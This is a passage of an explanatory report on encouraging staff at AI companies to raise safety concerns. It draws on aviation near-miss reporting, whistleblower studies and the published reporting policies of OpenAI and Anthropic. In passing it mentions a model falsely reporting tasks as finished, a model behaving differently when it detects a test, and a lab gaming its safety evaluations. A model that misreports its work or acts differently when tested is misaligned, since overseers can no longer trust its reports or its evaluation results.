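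Accident investigations also cover only the launches that ended badly. Suppose engineers object before 20 of 100 launches, and one of those 20 ends in disaster. The accident report would show that managers ignored a warning, but not that the other 19 objections came before safe flights. Ignoring the objections could still be a mistake, because a 5% chance of disaster would justify a delay if the disaster were 100 times as bad as the delay. Accident reports alone can't show how often objections are right, or how often managers listen and avoid a disaster.

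The testimony also has weaknesses. The Challenger commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. But before the launch he had heard that some people at Thiokol had initially recommended against it, and he did not pass that on.

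### A reporting system for near misses

Aviation has a way to learn from incidents that don't end in an accident. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

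NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised this role would discourage people from trusting a system it ran itself. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else.

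A pilot who reports her own mistake gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. The conditions, as set out in CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, are that:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the case did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years; and
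- she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

A safety analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter but keeps the details of the incident. The pilot can keep the confirmation of her report as proof that she filed it in time. According to Air Facts Journal, a federal rule bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. The analysts send alerts to organizations that can fix the hazards. They also put selected reports in a public database and publish a monthly newsletter, so an airline can learn from a competitor's near miss without knowing which competitor was involved.

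NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The average for 2025 was 11,000, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025). In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. The count is also a poor measure of safety because, as in Edmondson's hospital study, it depends on how willing people are to report. When reported violations fell in a separate programme, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs it, cautioned that staff might be reporting less.

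In the earlier calculation, immunity reduces what a person stands to lose by speaking up (c), and alerts raise the chance that a report changes something (r). The FAA can offer immunity because it controls the penalty. It can't stop an airline from passing over a pilot for promotion after she files a report, but removing her name from the report helps prevent this.

### Just culture and blameless postmortems

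The immunity conditions reflect what safety specialists call just culture. An organisation should not punish honest errors, because people would then hide them, but it should not excuse recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a widely used version for hospitals in 2001. He recommended consoling a person who makes a slip, coaching one who takes a risky shortcut without seeing the danger, and disciplining one who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. An AI company could apply the same distinctions to an evaluator who misreads a log, one who skips a slow test because everyone does, and one who deletes a failed result before a launch meeting.

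Shortcuts are the hardest case. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing one person achieves little. The FAA's policy is stricter and gives no immunity to a pilot who takes a familiar shortcut, because the pilot does so deliberately. But deviance becomes normal through shortcuts that everyone takes, so the reporting system may miss some of the behaviour that most needs reporting. Sidney Dekker, another writer on just culture, argues that the more important issue is who decides which behaviour is unacceptable. If the head of product decides whether the evaluator was reckless, the evaluator may reasonably keep quiet.

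Software companies have a related practice, the blameless postmortem. John Lunney and Sue Lueder describe Google's version in a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by the engineers who keep the company's services running. Teams agree beforehand which events require a postmortem, such as data loss or an outage above a certain length. After such an event, they write down what happened, its effects, its causes and what they will change. They assume that everyone involved meant well and did what seemed right with the information available. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team shares the result widely.

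If an engineer switches off the wrong safeguard, investigators who blame her would recommend more care. In a blameless postmortem, they might find that two switches had nearly identical names and recommend renaming one. Renaming it would also protect the next engineer, and the first engineer has less reason to hide her mistake if she won't be blamed for it.

Postmortems depend on someone noticing a failure, and an overconfident sentence in a system card doesn't set off an alarm the way an outage does. An AI company could require a postmortem whenever an outside tester disproves a claim the company has published about a model. Reviewers would ask what the author knew when she wrote the claim and who, if anyone, removed a caveat.

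### Thirty whistleblowers

Reporting systems and postmortems work best when the organisation wants to know about problems, but whistleblowers often face one that doesn't. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields for each case. They left a field blank when the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

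At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive, although few had access to a scheme that could have paid them. The main deterrents were fear of retaliation (43–83% of cases), doubt that anyone would act (40–83%) and social pressure (47–77%). Where the evidence was clear, 13 of 18 cases involved fear and 12 of 17 involved doubt, so doubt was about as common as fear, even among people who reported anyway. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it.

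Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The share who seek anonymity is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because anonymous cases are less likely to become famous. The sample also includes only people who reported successfully. Those who stayed silent may have feared retaliation at the same 70% rate, in which case fear would not explain who speaks up.

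Beri and Baker propose a government office for AI whistleblowers. It would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have a case, and pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays 10–30%, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share because they risk lucrative careers. They also want a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who receive threats, and enough staff to read the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

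The proposal suits cases where a company breaks a law, because the office can share a penalty only if one is imposed. It offers much less to an evaluator who thinks a lawful release needs another month of tests. The advice service might help her most, by telling her early whether the office can handle her concern.

### What carries over to AI

Aviation's reporting system relies on frequent near misses, agreed standards and an independent recipient for reports, NASA. AI development has frequent near misses and some agreed standards, but no established equivalent of NASA's role.

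AI companies have internal channels for raising concerns, and some publish reports on incidents. But no neutral body routinely collects reports of honest mistakes from staff across the industry, removes their names and shares the lessons with every competitor. Setting one up would be harder than in aviation, where a pilot's report is one among thousands. Perhaps six people know about a fault in an unreleased AI model, so their manager could guess who reported it even without a name. The details might also expose trade secrets or show others how to misuse the model. A neutral body would also need staff who understand the technology, and many such people work for those companies.

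Near misses are plentiful in AI, because models misbehave in tests far more often than they cause disasters. They are harder to recognise than in aviation, where a crew that almost hits a mountain usually knows it, because an evaluator with three odd results often can't be sure they indicate a problem. A reporting system for AI would have to accept reports from staff who are unsure whether they have found a problem, along with an estimate of how likely it is to be real.

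After the missing recipient for reports, the biggest gap between AI and aviation is the lack of shared standards. A pilot who flies below her assigned altitude has broken a rule that every airline shares. AI companies mostly write their own safety frameworks, so one company may report as an incident what another considers normal. Immunity like the FAA's would also remove little of the risk an AI engineer takes by admitting a mistake, because she has more to fear from her employer than from the government.

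Agreed standards would not be enough on their own. Before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA already had written launch criteria and several levels of formal review, and its managers certified each shuttle as ready to fly.

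## Interviews with and surveys of people who build AI

Unlike the shuttle investigators, researchers who study AI companies have to rely on the people who agree to talk to them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar matters. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, with an average of about 200. Only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what people say about their work.

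More than 120 of the studies, about three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This is a count of papers, so it doesn't show what share of practitioners agree. Many of the interviewees also specialise in responsible AI, and specialists tend to think their own field deserves more money. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applicants. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study frontier companies, which build the most advanced models.

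Practitioners describe five kinds of obstacle to raising concerns: lacking authority, believing that speaking up won't change anything, being afraid, not knowing where to report, and having no agreed threshold for when a worry is worth raising.

### A lack of authority

Staff who check models for bias or privacy problems often work to deadlines and budgets that product teams set. People interviewed by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and by Smith and colleagues (2025) said that short deadlines limited them to surface-level checks. Several other studies in the review describe leaders pushing back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Rakova and colleagues (2021) reported that the fast pace and the pursuit of profit left this work short of resources. Ali and Christin (2023) studied staff who promote ethics inside companies and identified the priority given to product launches as a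 barrier. They also report that outsiders dismissed these corporate initiatives as "ethics theater", so these staff may face doubts about their work both inside and outside their companies.

According to Deng and colleagues, staff without authority try to persuade those who have it by pointing to regulation, customer demand, the company's reputation and long-term profit. For example, an evaluator might say that a biased model could break European law rather than that it is unfair. This raises the chance that her report changes something (r), especially in a company with a strong legal department. It works less well for a worry that no law covers and no customer has raised, such as a suspicion that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Practitioners in many studies said that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

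In studies from 2023 onwards, more companies have dedicated responsible-AI staff and routine tests. Before then, this work had often depended on individual advocates. In 2023, Vaast (2025) re-interviewed 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, who thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. But a responsible-AI role does not in itself give someone a say over the launch date, and practitioners still report far fewer staff for this work than for building models.

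Lack of power is also the main theme of *It's about power*, an earlier study of software engineers by Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023). Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, because of their own insecure circumstances and their employers' incentives. Widder and colleagues conclude that people need collective power to fix problems, not just training to spot them.

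*It's about power* surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, and let them decide what counted as a concern. Some objected to the purpose of the software, such as military use. An engineer who objects to a weapons contract wants the company to give up the business, while one who doubts a safeguard may only want two more days of tests. The study may therefore overstate how much authority the second engineer needs.

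### Speaking up without effect

For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues recruited 217 people with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 123 said that their employer's software raised ethical issues, such as selling users' data or neglecting users with disabilities. The table shows how many of those who answered each follow-up question chose "rarely" or "never".

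| Question | "Rarely" or "never" |
|---|---:|
| Did you give senior colleagues your view on ethical issues? | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Were you able to intervene when you noticed an issue? | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Did telling senior colleagues influence the final product? | 31 of 116 (27%) |

Most of these people said they had spoken up. More complained of having little effect than of keeping quiet. About 61% felt their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues. Separately, 68 of 181 respondents said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical.

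People who gave senior colleagues their views more often also said that those views more often changed the product (a correlation of 0.585). This is consistent with people stopping when they think speaking up is futile. But persistence may also make changes more likely, or people who like their employer may answer both questions favourably.

Women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones. But the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones, so Olson and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of gender and race from those of the country and its employers. The sample is also a poor guide to percentages at AI companies, because it covers software in general and only 14% of respondents were data scientists.

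In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, run for researchers in Oslo, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This is another hint of unresolved concerns, but it doesn't show that the developers kept quiet, because some may have objected without success.

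People who see no effect from speaking up may eventually give up. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar cite a study in which developers coped with problems at work by going quiet and putting in less effort. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that coworkers had avoided responsible-AI work in favour of projects with better resources. If the most discouraged people change jobs, a later survey of the team will show that fewer people feel speaking up is futile, even though nothing has improved.

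### Fear, and the cost of losing influence

In 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on national security risks from AI. The company had spoken to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of the staff said in private. One thought their laboratory was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their laboratory's measures to contain a very capable system were too weak, even though the laboratory expected to build one soon.

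Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. This reason for silence differs from both fear of punishment and the belief that speaking up is pointless. Suppose an evaluator is sure a hazard is real and values preventing it at 100. If she goes public, she has a 30% chance of getting it fixed, which is worth 30. If she stays quiet, she expects five more decisions of the same importance, with a 10% chance of changing each from the inside, which is worth 5 × 0.1 × 100 = 50. She therefore says nothing in public.

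The weakness in this reasoning is that it can give the same answer every year. She will probably still expect five more important decisions next year, so she may never go public. The reasoning makes sense only if she uses her influence and 10% is a realistic estimate of it. People who have had little effect so far may overestimate what they will achieve later.

Staff at frontier companies have also spoken to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company staff who have concerns. One expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official reporting channel, rather than dismissal. This resembles the milder fears in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues. Such fears have some basis, since Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 43–57% of their cases. But most of the people in those cases eventually reported outside the organisation.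 An engineer who only tells an internal committee about a skipped test may face a much smaller risk.

Perrigo doesn't say how many of the 200 experts were laboratory employees, or what share were worried. Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so it probably attracted the most worried people. The article is reasonable evidence that leading companies employ such people and that some prefer to tell an outsider about their concerns in confidence, but it can't show how common they are.

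### Not knowing where to report

Most of the frontier-company insiders AIWI surveyed didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to the introduction to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast's interview with AIWI's founder. The introduction gives no sample size, so the survey may have been small. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Asking where to report a concern can suggest that one has something to report. A company can easily remove this obstacle by sending everyone the policy before anyone needs it.

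People who don't know the formal channel can still tell their manager. AIWI has published case studies of six publicly identified whistleblowers or groups at AI and technology companies, and four of the six raised their concern internally first. AIWI compiled the cases from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but it didn't ask the companies for their side. The cases also provide little evidence of how often internal reports succeed, because an engineer whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to go to a regulator and so wouldn't appear among them.

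Data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, have fewer ways to raise concerns than employees do. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which annotators had few ways to challenge instructions that might introduce bias. Many worked to tight deadlines for an outside supplier or through an online platform, with little or no direct contact with the AI team. An annotator may be the first to notice, for example, that the instructions treat one dialect as rude, but she can't use the company's reporting policy if it covers only the company's own staff.

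### When a worry is serious enough

Practitioners also disagree about what a safety concern is. In interviews for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), people who build products on existing models answered a broad question about AI safety by talking about specific engineering failures, such as false statements, leaks of private data, bias and unreliability. Developers like these might not regard a colleague's worry that a model could evade human control as part of their job. In a company where safety mainly means preventing catastrophe, an engineer may decide that a privacy leak is too minor for the safety team.

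For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners about bias. They were unsure how to apply broad ethical expectations to their work, and often had to justify fairness checks to people who cared about deadlines and budgets. Several wanted outside standards, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Nine people are too few to support a general claim, but in more than 100 of the studies in the larger review, researchers also found responsible-AI tools and guidance too abstract for the decisions that engineers make.

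If a policy asks staff to report "significant safety concerns", an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem has to decide whether 20% is significant. A company could instead tell her to report anything she thinks has at least a 10% chance of justifying a delay. She might still misjudge the probability, but she and her manager would be applying the same rule.

Some concerns are also hard to put into numbers. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common ethics practices, such as short documents about a model's performance and limits, give quantified claims more authority and push people's lived experience aside. Boisjoly faced a similar demand for numbers before Challenger's launch. Widder recommends still using measurements, but with "humble technical practices" that make clear what they cannot show. An evaluator might, for example, write next to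 a test score that nobody who wrote the test speaks the language in which users have complained.

### Overstating what the numbers show

Measurements can also make people too confident. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues looked at data scientists who used tools meant to explain a model's behaviour. The data scientists relied too heavily on charts that they didn't fully understand, and talked themselves into accepting suspicious results. The charts may have left them with no doubts to report, and nothing suggests that they were afraid to speak.

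Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the measures they had picked to justify the model as fair. Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten measures, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a team that can choose which measure to report will usually find one that makes the model look fair. Choosing the measure before running the tests would prevent this.

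If a team keeps poor records, even an honest analyst may be unable to tell a manager how far to trust a result. In a field study of data scientists, Passi and Jackson found that teams had documented too little about how they chose a model's inputs and the measures of its success. This left the evaluation results ambiguous and made the model's outputs harder to explain.

There is less evidence on overstatement at frontier companies. One unnamed expert, described as having direct knowledge of an unnamed laboratory's practices, told Gladstone that in their judgement the laboratory was gaming its safety evaluations by adjusting models to pass questions known in advance. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, the more sceptical participants said that frontier companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because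 they depend on investors. Their point concerns abilities rather than safety, but a company that rewards confident claims about its models' abilities may also get confident claims about their safety.

### Who takes part, and who doesn't

The people who volunteer for such studies can differ from their colleagues in ways that distort the results. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees have a concern they haven't reported, and that half of those 200 are frightened. A researcher invites everyone to an interview:

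| Group | Employees | Share who agree | Interviewees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concerned, not frightened | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Concerned and frightened | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| No unreported concern | 800 | 5% | 40 |

Of the 72 interviewees, 32 (44%) have an unreported concern, although the true share is 20%. Only 2 of those 32 (6%) are frightened, although the true share is half. The study therefore overstates how common unreported concerns are and understates how common fear is among the people who have them. A reader might conclude that the company needs to deal with futility, when fear is at least as big a problem.

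Employers can also influence who talks. Olson and colleagues made most of their questions optional because many respondents had probably signed non-disclosure agreements. Employees who need permission to give an interview may get it more easily if they are content. Researchers who recruit former employees would have the opposite problem, because those who left over a dispute may have more to say than those who left for a better salary.

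All the participants from frontier companies in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that their companies regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself. One had been impressed that leaders raised their own worries and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics in the study often said they had given the subject little thought. The frontier participants' accounts are evidence against the idea that leading companies forbid talk of serious risk. But it is easier to discuss a danger that may arrive in a few years than to tell the head of product that next week's release should wait. A company could welcome the first conversation and discourage the second, so both these researchers and Gladstone's interviewees could be telling the truth.

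An anonymous survey might reach people who would refuse an interview. AIWI developed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension, and covers which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any question and don't have to name their employer. AIWI has promised a report, but by June 2026 it had posted no results on the survey's page.

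Anonymity makes it harder to keep impostors out. AIWI plans to recruit through routes that give some indication of who respondents are, include trivial questions whose answers only insiders should know, and look for odd patterns in how people complete the form. AIWI promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These conflicting statements may deter nervous evaluators from responding.

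People who already know and trust a whistleblowers' organisation will also be more likely to respond, and they may be unusually doubtful about internal channels. AIWI won't know whether people who didn't complete the survey were content, frightened or busy. An independent body would need the companies' cooperation, but it could use staff lists to invite a random sample and follow up people who didn't reply, which would at least show how many had declined.

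## Company policies and laws on raising concerns

A published reporting policy lets an AI company's staff see where a report would go before they send one. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

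### A report at Anthropic

On a web page last updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists three ways for staff to raise concerns about AI safety: an emergency system for incidents where someone may be using its services to do harm, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety framework. For example, an evaluator who thinks her team skipped a test that the RSP requires could report it through the anonymous channel, or use the forum if she only wants to suggest that the team run the test next time.

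That channel runs on software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Her report, even if anonymous, goes first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who helped to run the company. If the report is about him, it goes to Anthropic's president instead.

Anthropic's research partners and the outside organisations that test its models also seem able to use the channel, although AIWI was still trying to find out who qualifies. Anthropic describes reporting an RSP violation internally as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. This matters because the RSP is voluntary, while California's main whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct.

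In 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing policy covered much more than its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It listed breaches of law, credible safety concerns even where no specific policy is broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading claims about what its AI can do. An evaluator could report a concern under the last category if a system card claimed more than her tests supported. But Anthropic had not published the whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could not check these answers.

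The usefulness of a channel for reporting breaches of the RSP also depends on what the RSP promises. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the retreat, in that rewrite, from its commitments to pause. Once a company removes a promise, staff can no longer report it for breaking that promise. An evaluator who thinks that training should pause would have to argue for it as a matter of judgement, but the anonymous channel is for violations.

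### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. An evaluator who has seen a model falsely report a task as finished in 3 of 40 runs could therefore raise it without showing that anyone broke a rule. Her report would go through these steps:

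1. She normally raises the concern in ordinary work discussions, where OpenAI thinks people can best settle such matters. At any time, she can also go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports.
2. Compliance discusses the concern with people who know the subject. They check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information.
3. Compliance may conclude that they do. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, to the company's Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
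4. Compliance tells her when the review has ended.

This process could correct one of the failures before Challenger's launch, when four senior officials did not know that Thiokol had ever objected. A reviewer who checked what those officials knew could have told them. The process would have helped little if they had known and still wanted to launch, because it checks who made the decision and what information they had, but does not assess whether the decision was right.

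OpenAI states that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, though a report of misconduct can lead to one. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. The policy's section on safety concerns has no deadlines, so an evaluator who reports a problem a week before a launch can't tell whether the review will finish in time.

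Misconduct can also be hard to tell apart from a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. A skipped test could be either, depending on whether someone skipped it on purpose. An evaluator who reports the skipped test may not know, but she has a reason to sound surer than she is, because a report that alleges intent could get a formal investigation.

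The safety category in OpenAI's October 2024 policy covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The policy referred concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them, so a doubt about a launch could go straight back to the people planning it (OpenAI, 2024). The 2026 version adds a reviewer from outside the team, but its main text no longer bans attempts to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI now says it can't access the metadata that would identify them.

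Under the 2026 policy, retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and deliberately isolating someone for raising a concern. It does not include "honest feedback or performance management". Without some such exception, managers could not criticise the work of anyone who had filed a report. But if the evaluator gets her first poor review a month after reporting, she and her manager may disagree about whether it is honest feedback or retaliation.

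The policy also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and proper debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is fair, and OpenAI acknowledges that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. But an evaluator who already suspects that speaking up is futile may take these statements as confirmation.

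### Where OpenAI draws the line at trade secrets

Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report concerns to a government authority without telling the company first. The policy's examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the California attorney general, whose hotline takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) also distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and gave national security as a reason. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

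The distinction is reasonable. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's engineers. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it.

Staff who need an outside opinion on an ambiguous result can use Third Opinion, a service offered by AIWI, to ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This should work for general questions about test design, but less well when the answer depends on the details of an unreleased model.

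The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an evaluator immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover her if she believes that a model is dangerous but legal.

### What the other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) compared companies' policies before Anthropic published its RSP policy and OpenAI revised its own. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better and individual scores go up to 10.

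| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Range of people with protection | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of finding the policy | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Information on reporting externally | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The three best companies scored 7 or 8 for their channels but below 5 overall, so they must have scored considerably lower on the rest of the assessment. Google had the highest average despite scoring 2 for how easily people could find its policy. Some of the evidence came from the companies themselves. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had no public policy at the time but described its protections in a survey response.

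Google DeepMind told the institute that it did have a public policy, Google's code of conduct, and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. AIWI does not count this as publishing a policy. The disagreement is about how much a company has to publish, since anyone can read the code but outsiders can't read the internal policies.

In the same survey, xAI said that it had a policy but kept it private. Of the safety concerns on the survey's list, the policy covered only violations of law, so an xAI engineer with a concern about a lawful release would have had no clear place to report it. The policy allowed anonymous reports but didn't specify any technical protection for the reporter's identity.

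Meta's case shows that staff may learn little from a policy about the consequences of speaking out. The institute's 2026 index describes Meta's policy as reasonable in quality but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An engineer deciding whether to report a skipped test will probably pay more attention to how Meta treats its critics than to the wording of its policy.

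For governance and accountability, the 2026 index gives Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the category's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The seven reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades are not a precise measure of reporting policies. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so reviewers had less evidence about it. Neither the index nor AIWI's ratings include Microsoft.

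### Investigators who work for the company

Critics worry that the people who handle reports answer to the managers they may have to investigate. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The 2026 revision gives Compliance the central role instead. AIWI welcomed the change, but found nothing to show how independent Compliance is from lawyers, human resources and executives. It also found no right to appeal the outcome.

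OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent its criticisms. By AIWI's count, the new version at least partly addresses 8 of its 13 recommendations. On independence, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that the people handling reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval.

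That answer is not enough, because an investigator with the authority to question the chief executive can still depend on the chief executive for a budget and a job. The same four companies' answers on retaliation were weaker. Three had defined penalties for it, but none described a specific remedy for the victim, such as compensation or reinstatement.

The US National Whistleblower Center advises staff to avoid internal channels in general, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI supports similar caution with two figures. It reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who reported internally first, and that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers did so. Suppose that both figures describe the same 1,000 whistleblowers, of whom 100 suffer retaliation:

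| First report | Whistleblowers | Suffer retaliation | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inside the company | 750 | 95 | 12.7% |
| Outside the company | 250 | 5 | 2.0% |

In this example, reporting internally is about six times as risky, although most people who do it come to no harm. The real comparison is less clear because the two figures describe different groups. A company also can't retaliate against someone for going to a regulator if it doesn't know she did. The figures cover whistleblowers who took their cases to the SEC, so they are little guide to what happens to an evaluator who tells Compliance about a skipped test and gets the team to run it.

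Internal promises can also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that a company's policy does not create legal rights unless it explicitly grants them, and that most US technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason. An evaluator who loses her job after reporting a concern may therefore need protection in law as well as in company policy. AIWI recommends getting independent legal advice before reporting anything serious.

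### No figures on outcomes

None of the leading AI companies regularly publishes figures on what happens to reports of concerns. AIWI's *AI Companies* is an open call that asks companies first to publish their policies and then to show how well those policies work. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the number of retaliation complaints and how many people left the company after reporting. It also suggests surveying staff on whether they know about the reporting system and trust it.

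Some companies in other industries already publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which did so. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This fits Edmondson's finding that good hospital units reported more errors, but it doesn't show that the extra reports prevented fines or lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

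Even honestly reported figures from an AI company could be hard to interpret. Suppose a company receives four safety reports in a year and finds no retaliation. If each person who reported independently had a 53% chance of suffering retaliation, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.47⁴, or about 5%, so the result doesn't rule out a high risk. Combining figures from several years would make them more informative and make it harder to identify anyone.

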